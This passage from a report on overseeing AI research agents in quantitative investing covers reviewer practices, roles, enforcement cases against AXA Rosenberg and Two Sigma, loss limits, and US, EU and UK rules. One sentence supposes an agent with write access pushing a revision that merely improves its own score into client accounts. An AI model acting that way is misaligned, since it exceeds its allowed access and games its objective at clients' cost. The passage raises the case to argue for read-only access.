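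Research mostly favours models over human discretion. Alpha Architect (2014) reviews more than 60 years of studies and concludes that simple models beat experts' discretionary decisions, though the firm manages money with such models and so has a commercial interest in that conclusion. The evidence from hedge funds is more mixed. Harvey, Rattray and colleagues (2017) compared systematic and discretionary funds in *Man vs. Machine*, using data on 9,137 funds up to 2014. LeCompte, in *The Value of Fund Manager Discretion?*, reports that the systematic macro funds had an alpha of 4.9% a year after fees, compared with 1.6% for the discretionary ones. Among equity funds the figures were almost the same, at 1.1% and 1.2%. Rattray worked at Man Group, which sells systematic funds.

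Discretionary funds look better in more recent years. An analysis published by the investment association CAIA found that discretionary and systematic funds performed similarly from 2009 to 2020, but that systematic funds did worse from 2018 and especially badly in the Covid crisis. One explanation it offers is that people adapted faster to a pandemic, which had no precedent in the models' data.

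These comparisons are only indirect evidence about vetoes, because they cover whole funds, and the manager of a discretionary fund usually has no model to overrule. A direct test would compare the same model's returns with and without its owners' interventions.

The case for allowing vetoes is that a person can have information that the model lacks. The psychologist Paul Meehl gave the classic example of a formula that predicts whether a man will go to the cinema tonight. Even if the formula is better than any expert, someone who knows that the man broke his leg this morning should overrule it. In a fund, the equivalent might be a takeover bid announced an hour ago or a data feed that has frozen. But people see such exceptions too often. A manager who switches off a rule after three bad months usually has no new information except the losses, which the rule's designers expected from time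 to time. Acadian's *Choosing to Lose* found that discretionary managers in emerging markets chased past returns when choosing countries, and switching off a rule because it has just lost money is the same habit. Acadian is a systematic manager, so it too has an interest in this finding.

Firms can't easily tell from profits whether their overrides help. Suppose an approved rule has a Sharpe ratio of 0.5 and earns 5% a year above cash, and a manager switches it off for two months every year. If the choice of months is no better than random, the overrides cost about 0.8% a year. But the skipped months would have to add up to 16 years before the lost profit had an expected t-statistic of 2, and at two months a year that takes 96 years.

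The timing of the veto also matters. Suppose an executive vetoes 90% of unsound theories and 20% of sound ones. Among the agent's original 1,000 theories, only about one veto in 450 rejects a sound theory. After the screen and two independent reviewers, 5.1 sound theories and 0.5 unsound ones remain. At the same veto rates, the executive would now reject one sound theory and about half an unsound one, so two vetoes in three would be mistakes. This is a good argument for using the veto freely on new proposals and tightly limiting overrides of rules that have already passed every test. Live overrides should be mainly for facts that the tests could not have included.

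### Five practices, and the evidence for them

The first practice is to have reviewers judge a theory before they see its backtest. They receive the rationale, the formula and the predicted direction, and write down how likely they think the theory is to be sound. Reviewers who know that every theory has passed a screen already know part of the result, so the firm should include some that failed. It can then also check whether reviewers scored the theories that passed higher than those that failed. Participants in Choi and colleagues' experiment chose a portfolio before they saw the advice, and they kept much of that portfolio. But all of them chose first, so the experiment can't show whether doing so protected them.

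Software should enforce the order by keeping the results hidden until the reviewer has saved a judgement. More generally, Subramanian saw it as his job at Citadel to make good research practice easy to follow by building it into the software.

The second practice is independent replication. Someone who hasn't seen the agent's code writes new code from the written description of the theory and compares the two sets of trades. This can catch programming errors, and it exposes descriptions that don't match the code. Ken Griffin, Citadel's founder, says that reproducing a finance paper took staff six to eight weeks and now takes an agent two or three hours, according to NDTV's *What Takes PhDs Two Months, AI Is Doing In 2 Hours*. At that speed, a firm can replicate every theory that reaches review. Huang and colleagues' results suggest that the replicating agent should run on a different model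 from the original, and that a person should make the judgement calls. Even an independent replication uses the same past prices, so it can't show whether the pattern in them was luck.

Firms can also plant faulty theories in the queue, much as airport security software inserts images of weapons into scans of real luggage. The firm prepares theories with known faults, such as profits that come from misdated earnings or code that doesn't match the hypothesis. Reviewers know that some theories are planted but not which ones, and the system blocks the planted ones from trading. As soon as reviewers decide on a theory, they learn whether it was planted. The main benefit is this quick feedback, which markets don't provide. In Shaw and Nave's third experiment, quick feedback combined with a small bonus doubled how often people rejected bad advice.

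That experiment is encouraging but indirect evidence, since it used short puzzles rather than investment theories. Planting faulty theories also takes up reviewers' time and measures their performance only roughly. A reviewer who approves 10% of faulty theories in the long run could easily approve anywhere from one to nine of 50 planted ones. This is precise enough to detect that a reviewer has stopped paying attention, but not to rank colleagues. The planted faults have to resemble real ones, or reviewers will learn to spot only the planted ones.

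The fourth practice is to record a reason for every override before it takes effect. The person making the override writes down the fact that the model lacks, what they expect to happen, and the date on which the override ends. Meanwhile, the firm tracks the trades the model would have made. The firm can rarely judge an override by its profit, but it can often check the stated fact within days. If "the data feed has frozen" is true nine times in ten and "the market feels wrong" never leads to anything checkable, the firm can keep the first kind of override and forbid the second. The record would also supply the direct comparison that the hedge fund studies lack. Evidence that accountability affects automation bias gives this practice some indirect support, but it doesn't show that written reasons make overrides better. A firm should be careful about banning overrides altogether, since Choi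 and colleagues cite research in which people resisted algorithms less when they kept some control over the final decision. Letting a manager halve a position for five days, but never increase it, may give them enough control.

Finally, reviewers need enough time to reject theories. A committee that meets for two hours a week and spends half an hour on each theory can judge about 200 a year. If the agent sends it 1,000, it has about six minutes for each. Fifty planted theories would take up a quarter of the 200 reviews. The firm should therefore tighten the screen until the queue fits the committee's hours. Any theory the committee doesn't reach should stay out of the portfolio, so that nobody has to find a fatal flaw by a deadline to stop it from trading. A reviewer's verdict of "not enough evidence" should also keep a theory out, with no further paperwork for the reviewer.

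According to the abstract of Shaw and Nave's *Thinking — Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, time pressure in one experiment changed how well people did overall, but faulty advice reduced their accuracy with or without it. More time alone is therefore unlikely to prevent over-reliance, but the committee can't use the other four practices without it.

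## Assigning responsibility, monitoring and meeting legal duties

The committee's work on a theory mostly ends when it approves the theory and the firm starts to risk money on it. After that, engineers will change the systems around the rule, vendors will change its data, and the rule may stop making money. The firm has to decide beforehand who is responsible for dealing with each of these. The research agent can't be held responsible, because nobody can fine it, dismiss it or question it under oath.

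### Who builds, who checks and who approves

Suppose the committee approves the rebound rule from the running example, which buys large US shares that have fallen over five days on heavy trading. The researcher who ran the agent that found the rule counts as its builder, even though software wrote the theory and the code.

| Role | Duties | What the role excludes |
|---|---|---|
| Builder | Runs the agent, describes the rule and its known weaknesses, keeps the trial ledger complete | Approving the rule or putting it into live trading |
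| Validator | Rebuilds the rule, checks the data and the ledger, tries to make the rule fail | Pay that depends on how many theories pass |
| Approver | Decides whether to trade the rule, with how much money and within what limits | Editing the rule during approval |
| Engineer | Installs exactly the version that the approver signed | Changing its settings |
| Risk manager | Watches the limits and stops trading when the rule breaks one | Restarting it alone |

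The Federal Reserve's guidance for banks, *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), calls the validator's job "effective challenge". The validator needs the expertise to find faults, enough independence to stay objective, and enough standing in the organisation to get things changed. Standing is easy to overlook because it doesn't appear on an organisation chart.

Under the guidance, the rigor of the review matters more than which department does it, which helps small firms. Two researchers can validate each other's rules, provided neither loses a bonus for rejecting one. They may still be lenient with each other, so it makes sense to pay an outside validator for the largest positions. The guidance also calls for validation before a model's first use. If an urgent need prevents that, it suggests limiting the model's use or monitoring it more closely. An investment firm can seldom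 claim an urgent need for a rule that takes years of returns to judge.

### AXA Rosenberg: an error that the chairman kept quiet

AXA Rosenberg managed money for institutions with a model that chose shares largely without human involvement. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US investment advisers, described what went wrong in its order *In the Matter of AXA Rosenberg Group LLC* (2011).

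The model estimated returns and risks separately, and an optimizer weighed the two to recommend a portfolio. In April 2007 the firm introduced a new risk model, and two programmers wrote the code that linked it to the optimizer. Some risk figures arrived as decimals and others as percentages, and the code failed to convert the decimals. A figure of 0.05, meaning 5%, would have been treated as 0.05%, a hundredth of its proper size. As a result, the optimizer gave almost no weight to the risks common to shares in the same industry or country.

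Nobody independent checked the programmers' code, and the simulations before launch missed the error. An employee found it in June 2009 while comparing the risk model with its planned successor. He wanted to fix it at once, but a man the order calls only a "Senior Official" overruled him. A second order, *In the Matter of Barr M. Rosenberg* (2011), identifies the official as Rosenberg, the firm's co-founder and chairman, who had written the original model. Rosenberg told the staff who knew about the error to keep quiet and leave it in place until the new version was ready. When a director asked about the model's poor performance that October, he replied that he was "not aware of significant" mistakes.

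Some senior officers knew of the error by September 2009, when the firm began to correct it. The chief executive learned of it in late November, and clients learned of it in April 2010, two weeks after SEC examiners arrived at the offices. Some clients had been complaining for months that their portfolios held too much of certain industries, and staff had blamed market volatility.

The error affected 608 of 1,421 portfolios and cost clients $216.8 million. The firm agreed to repay that sum and pay a $25 million penalty. Rosenberg agreed to pay $2.5 million and to be barred from the industry. Both settled without admitting or denying the findings.

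One of the firm's written policies required staff to tell top management about any control failure that cost $25,000 or more, and this one cost over 8,000 times as much. The firm also told clients that an investment committee reviewed changes to the model, but the committee rarely met. When it approved the correction, some members didn't know that the change fixed an error.

The error went unnoticed for about 26 months and remained in place for another three to four months after it was found, so an independent check of the code before launch would probably have prevented most of the loss. The tester could have set one industry's risk extremely high and checked whether the optimizer sold its stocks. A reporting line that bypassed the chairman would have shortened the delay after the discovery and prevented most of the deception. Only Rosenberg and a small group around him had full access to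 the code, although a separate team in London was already close to finding the error through its own tests in August 2009.

The SEC (2012) later credited a former senior executive of the firm for substantial cooperation, and published its decision partly to show other insiders when they can expect the same credit.

### The approval file

The trial ledger records how the agent found the rule. The approval file records what the firm agreed to trade, and it should contain:

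- A plain description of the rule, its purpose and its market, with any uses that the approver has ruled out.
- A hash that covers the code, the settings and the data sources, plus the model version and prompt if the rule calls a language model.
- The validator's report, including objections that the builder did not resolve.
- The expected return, volatility, beta, turnover and trading cost, each with a range.
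- The position limits, the loss limits and the stopping rule.
- The names of the builder, validator and approver, with dates and reasons.
- The names of the people who can stop trading, and the date of the next review.

The firm can later use the expected ranges to check how the rule is behaving. If the file gives a beta between −0.1 and 0.1 and the portfolio has a beta of 0.4 after a year, the rule is not doing what the firm approved, even if it has made money. Without a written range, it is easier for someone to justify the 0.4 after the fact.

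### Changes after approval

If an algorithm is changed after approval, a firm can end up trading a different rule from the one it approved. In its *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026), the EU's markets regulator, the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), defines a material change as any modification that may alter an algorithm's behaviour, risk or compliance with the rules. Examples include new decision logic, new markets, a different data supplier, altered risk thresholds and the retraining of a machine learning component. Firms have to timestamp, approve and record such changes, and test the algorithm again.

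ESMA also warns that small recalibrations can add up to a material change that nobody has tested. Suppose the firm refits its model every month, and each new version's forecasts have a correlation of 0.99 with the previous version's. Each change looks unimportant, but if the monthly changes are unrelated to each other, the correlation with the approved version falls to about 0.89 after a year and 0.79 after two. The firm should therefore keep running the approved version without trading on it, and compare the live version's forecasts with those. If it requires a new validation once the correlation drops below 0.95, this model will need one after six months.

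Some changes can't wait for committee approval. If a data feed fails before the market opens, for example, two people together could be allowed to make an emergency change, as long as it only reduces or halts trading and the validator reviews it within days.

### Two Sigma: a weakness that the firm knew about

Two Sigma is a large hedge fund firm in New York. In a settled order of 16 January 2025, the SEC found that employees had recognised weaknesses in the firm's investment models by March 2019, but that the firm did not address them until August 2023. The weaknesses left live models open to unauthorised changes. Two Sigma paid $90 million in penalties without admitting or denying the findings.

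The SEC alleges in *Quantitative Model Developer Charged with Defrauding Registered Investment Advisers* (2025) that in the meantime, between November 2021 and August 2023, Two Sigma model developer Jian Wu secretly altered at least 14 models he had created or helped to create. According to the SEC, he presented their forecasts as original, but his changes made them largely copy those of the firm's other models. It says the firm then bought and sold in amounts it had not intended, which cost some clients at least $165 million. Two Sigma repaid them.

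Wu's pay depended partly on his models, and prosecutors say the scheme earned him $23.5 million, according to Stempel's September 2025 Reuters report on the indictment. Two Sigma had dismissed him in 2024, and prosecutors described him as a fugitive. The charges against him are allegations, whereas a settled order covers the firm's failure to act on a known weakness.

Access control would have mattered most. Nobody whose pay depends on a model should be able to change the live version on their own. A program can also recompute the hash of the live code and settings each night and compare it with the hash in the approval file.

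Even without those controls, the firm could have checked for the copying directly by comparing the models' forecasts. If two unrelated models forecast returns for 3,000 shares, the correlation between their forecasts on a given day will usually lie within 0.04 of zero. A jump from 0.2 to 0.9 would stand out on the day it happened. The firm would not have had to wait years for returns, because it could compare the forecasts as soon as the models produced them.

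At AXA Rosenberg too few people could read the code, and at Two Sigma one person could apparently change a live model unnoticed. It is sensible to let many people read a live model but very few change it. A research agent should have read access only, because if it could write to the live settings, a mistaken revision, or one that merely improved the agent's score, could reach client accounts before anyone had seen it.

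### Limits and the power to stop trading

Position limits cap the damage from a fault that nobody has found yet. For the rebound rule, which might hold 50 shares, the approver could set these:

- No more than 4% of the strategy's money in one share.
- No more than 25% in one industry.
- No order larger than 1% of a share's usual daily trading.
- A pause if the strategy loses more than 2.5% in a day.

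At a volatility of 10% a year, a typical daily move is about 0.63%, so a loss of 2.5% is about four times that. The cause may be a real market shock, but a pause gives someone time to check. The firm has to calculate these figures outside the trading model. AXA Rosenberg's optimizer was supposed to control industry risk, and a separate program that added up the holdings in each industry could have shown that the optimizer was failing to do so.

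The risk manager needs to be able to stop trading without asking the builder, who will nearly always have a reason to wait. Restarting should take two people. The firm also has to define stopping in the approval file. Cancelling open orders and blocking new ones is quick and cheap, but selling the whole portfolio at once may cost more than the fault did, so the firm might sell a fifth of it each day instead. Rehearsing the stop every few months will show whether it works.

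A firm that uses a hosted model depends on the model's supplier. ESMA says a firm must be able to suspend or terminate outsourced algorithms without the supplier's consent or help. The firm should also know what its rule does if the language model it calls is unavailable or has been replaced.

### A stopping rule in numbers

The firm also has to decide how much money a correctly running strategy can lose before the firm abandons it. The Federal Reserve's guidance mentions performance thresholds but leaves each bank to set its own.

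One common rule is to stop when a strategy has fallen by a set amount from its highest value. Suppose the strategy has a volatility of 10% a year. If it is sound, it earns 5% a year above cash, a Sharpe ratio of 0.5. If it has failed, its edge is gone and trading costs make it lose 5% a year, a ratio of −0.5. For a strategy that starts at a high point, the average number of years until it reaches the limit is:

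average years = (e^(2SD) − 2SD − 1) / (2S²)

S is the Sharpe ratio and D is the permitted fall divided by the yearly volatility. With a permitted fall of 20%, D is 2. A failed strategy then runs for 2.3 years on average before it stops, and a sound one for 8.8 years. The table also shows the consequences over the first five years, as a share of the money invested.

| Permitted fall | Chance of stopping a sound strategy | Average profit lost by stopping it | Average time until a failed strategy stops | Average loss from a failed strategy |
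|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 98% | 18% | 0.7 years | 4% |
| 15% | 73% | 10% | 1.4 years | 7% |
| 20% | 41% | 5% | 2.3 years | 11% |
| 30% | 10% | 1% | 4.1 years | 17% |

A 10% limit stops nearly every sound strategy of this kind within five years. Raising the limit to 30% makes this rare, but lets a failed strategy lose money for about four years.

The best limit depends on how many of the firm's approved theories are sound. If half of them are, the 20% limit has the lowest average cost of the four, at about 8% of the money invested. If four in five are sound, 30% is best, and if only one in five is, 10% is best. A firm that has selected its theories carefully can therefore set a higher limit than one that trades whatever its agent produces.

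These figures assume steady volatility and independent daily returns. Real markets have turbulent periods, when a sound strategy will reach its limit more often. Even if all 30 of a firm's unrelated strategies were sound, the firm would expect to stop about 12 within five years under the 20% limit. It therefore makes sense to treat a stop as the start of a review and to keep the strategy running on paper in the meantime.

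The firm has to fix the loss limit before trading starts. A manager who raises it from 20% to 30% when the strategy is down 19% is choosing a limit suited to very reliable theories, just after seeing evidence that this theory may not be one. The firm can also monitor causes of poor returns that it can measure sooner than the returns themselves. If trading costs were twice as high as expected, or a new rule removed the forced selling the theory depends on, that would justify a review long before the strategy reached its limit.

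### Rules about orders and rules about theories

Most law on computer trading protects the market from faulty orders. If a program sells ten million shares instead of ten thousand, prices can collapse for everyone, so regulators require firms to guard against such errors. A program that places orderly trades based on a false theory mainly hurts the firm and its clients, and the law deals with that harm only indirectly.

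| Rules | Who is covered | Do they test for faulty orders? | Do they test whether the theory is sound? |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Advisers Act | Investment advisers | No specific tests | Only indirectly, through duties of care and honesty |
| EU algorithmic trading rules | Investment firms and direct members of exchanges | Yes, in detail | No |
| EU AI Act | Providers and users of AI systems | No | No |
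| UK algorithmic trading rules | Much the same as in the EU | Yes, in detail | No |
| US bank guidance on models | Mainly large banks | No | Yes, but it is not enforceable |

### What US advisers owe their clients

An adviser has a fiduciary duty to act in its clients' best interests and disclose all material facts. The SEC doesn't always have to show that anyone meant to deceive, because negligence is enough under the provisions it used against AXA Rosenberg's holding company.

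Rule 206(4)-7 also requires advisers registered with the SEC to have written compliance policies that fit their own operations. Inadequate policies are a violation even if the firm has broken no other rule. The SEC applied this to software in the AXA Rosenberg case, where it called the coding process a serious source of risk and faulted the company that built the model for lacking procedures to ensure that the model worked as clients had been told. By the same reasoning, an adviser that relies on a research agent needs policies for the agent's data, code and changes.

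That tests whether a model does what the firm says it does, so a worthless theory that runs as described could pass. The duty of care goes somewhat further. In a 2019 interpretation, the SEC said an adviser must investigate enough to avoid basing its advice on materially inaccurate or incomplete information. A client could argue that a backtest presented without the 99 that failed is incomplete. The argument seems reasonable, but neither enforcement case tested it, since one concerned a concealed error and the other unauthorised changes.

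The SEC's marketing rule comes closer to addressing the problem of selection. It treats a backtest as hypothetical performance, so an adviser that advertises one needs policies to ensure that it is relevant to the intended audience's finances and goals. The adviser must also give that audience enough information to understand the assumptions and risks. An advertisement that shows the agent's Sharpe ratio of 1.5 but omits the other 99 trials would be hard to defend. However, the rule's definition of an advertisement excludes hypothetical performance shown one-on-one to an investor in a private fund, which is how hedge funds often show it. The general ban on misleading investors still applies to those presentations.

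False claims about AI fall under the same duties. In March 2024 the SEC penalised two advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, a total of $400,000 for claiming to use AI in ways that they did not. The SEC had proposed a separate rule in 2023 on conflicts of interest from predictive technology, but withdrew it in June 2025.

### Testing and stopping algorithms in the EU

In the EU, algorithmic trading falls under MiFID II, the main law on investment services, and the technical standards in RTS 6. These rules require firms to check that an algorithm works properly with the trading venue's systems, test it in stressed scenarios, and show that their systems can handle twice the peak volume of the previous six months. Firms must also have limits that block oversized or badly priced orders, and a "kill" function that cancels every open order at once.

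These rules are legally binding. ESMA's briefing, which ESMA (2026) describes as non-binding, explains how supervisors should apply them. The briefing followed a 2024 review of firms' order controls by ESMA and national regulators, which came after a 2022 flash crash in Nordic markets.

Algorithmic trading regulations apply if a computer decides whether to place an order, or its timing, price or size, even if a trader must approve each order. They don't cover a program that only tells a trader about an opportunity, as long as no algorithm executes the trade. They therefore probably don't cover a research agent that writes theories for people to consider, but they will apply once a computer uses the agent's rule to generate orders.

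A firm that buys an algorithm from a supplier remains fully responsible for it. Fund managers are generally exempt from authorisation under MiFID II, but the main trading controls still apply to those that are direct members of an exchange. A manager that sends its orders through a broker may encounter these rules mostly as conditions set by the broker.

Neither MiFID II nor RTS 6 mentions AI, as Macfarlanes' *Algorithmic trading and artificial intelligence* points out, but ESMA expects firms to consider AI's influence in their annual self-assessments. The required tests are meant to prevent disorderly markets and abusive trading, so a strategy based on the best of 100 worthless theories could pass them all if its orders were small and correctly priced.

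### How far the EU AI Act reaches

The AI Act's heaviest duties apply to "high-risk" systems, including those listed in Annex III. The financial uses on that list are judging people's creditworthiness and pricing their life or health insurance. The list does not include trading shares or researching investment theories.

The high-risk duties are not yet in force either. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which took effect on 27 July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III and did not change the list. National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) warns companies not to treat the delay as a general pause. This is fair advice for a bank that scores borrowers, but it matters little to a fund that trades futures.

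A trading system can still count as an AI system under the Act, in which case some lighter duties apply. One of these, as amended in July, requires companies that use AI to take measures to support their staff's understanding of it. The earlier, stricter version required them to ensure that staff understood it well enough. Developers of general-purpose models also have duties, but these don't require anyone to check a theory that such a model writes about share prices.

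### Supervision in the UK

When the UK left the EU, it kept the algorithmic trading rules in domestic law, including its own version of RTS 6, so UK firms inherited very similar requirements for testing, order limits and a kill function. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which supervises these firms, has been moving inherited EU rules into its own handbook, so firms need to check the current wording. In August 2025, the FCA published a review of algorithmic trading controls at a group of trading firms.

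The UK puts more weight on named individuals. Under its Senior Managers and Certification Regime, each senior manager has a written statement of responsibilities, and the FCA can take action against a manager who fails to take reasonable steps to prevent a breach in the areas it covers. A manager therefore can't defend a breach by saying that a research agent chose the theory. Firms must also certify that the people who approve trading algorithms are fit for the role, though the Treasury proposed loosening the certification rules in 2025.

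In 2025 the FCA said it did not plan extra rules for AI and would rely on its existing ones. Those rules cover a firm's conduct and the safety of its orders, but set no standard of evidence for an investment theory.

### The bank guidance that asks the right question

For fifteen years, people who worked on model risk in the US usually started from SR 11-7, the Federal Reserve's 2011 guidance. On 17 April 2026 the Federal Reserve replaced it with SR 26-2, which describes effective challenge. Two other bank regulators, the OCC (*Model Risk Management*, 2026) and the FDIC (*Agencies Revise the Interagency Model Risk Management Guidance*, 2026), issued the same text.

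SR 26-2 comes closest to addressing whether a theory is sound. It recommends that a validator examine a model's assumptions, design and choice of data, and compare its output with what later happened. It also mentions testing on data and periods that the developers did not use. An investment firm that followed this advice would do much of the checking that a machine-generated theory needs.

However, the guidance addresses only banking organisations, mainly those with over $30 billion in assets, so it doesn't cover an independent hedge fund or asset manager. It sets no enforceable standards even for banks. Supervisors will not criticise a bank for departing from it alone, though regulators can still act on unsafe practices or broken laws.

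SR 26-2 excludes generative and agentic AI, which the regulators consider too new and fast-changing, and leaves banks to choose suitable controls for them. The research agent is therefore outside its scope, but the formula the agent writes may be covered, because the guidance still applies to conventional statistical models. A bank could follow the guidance closely when validating the selected formula and never ask how many others the agent had tried. However, the guidance's general advice to examine how a model was developed gives a good validator reason to ask.

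None of these rules requires a firm to keep a trial ledger, correct a Sharpe ratio for 100 attempts or hold back data for a final test. The firm has to decide to do so itself or be pressed by its clients, who can ask for the number of trials before they invest.
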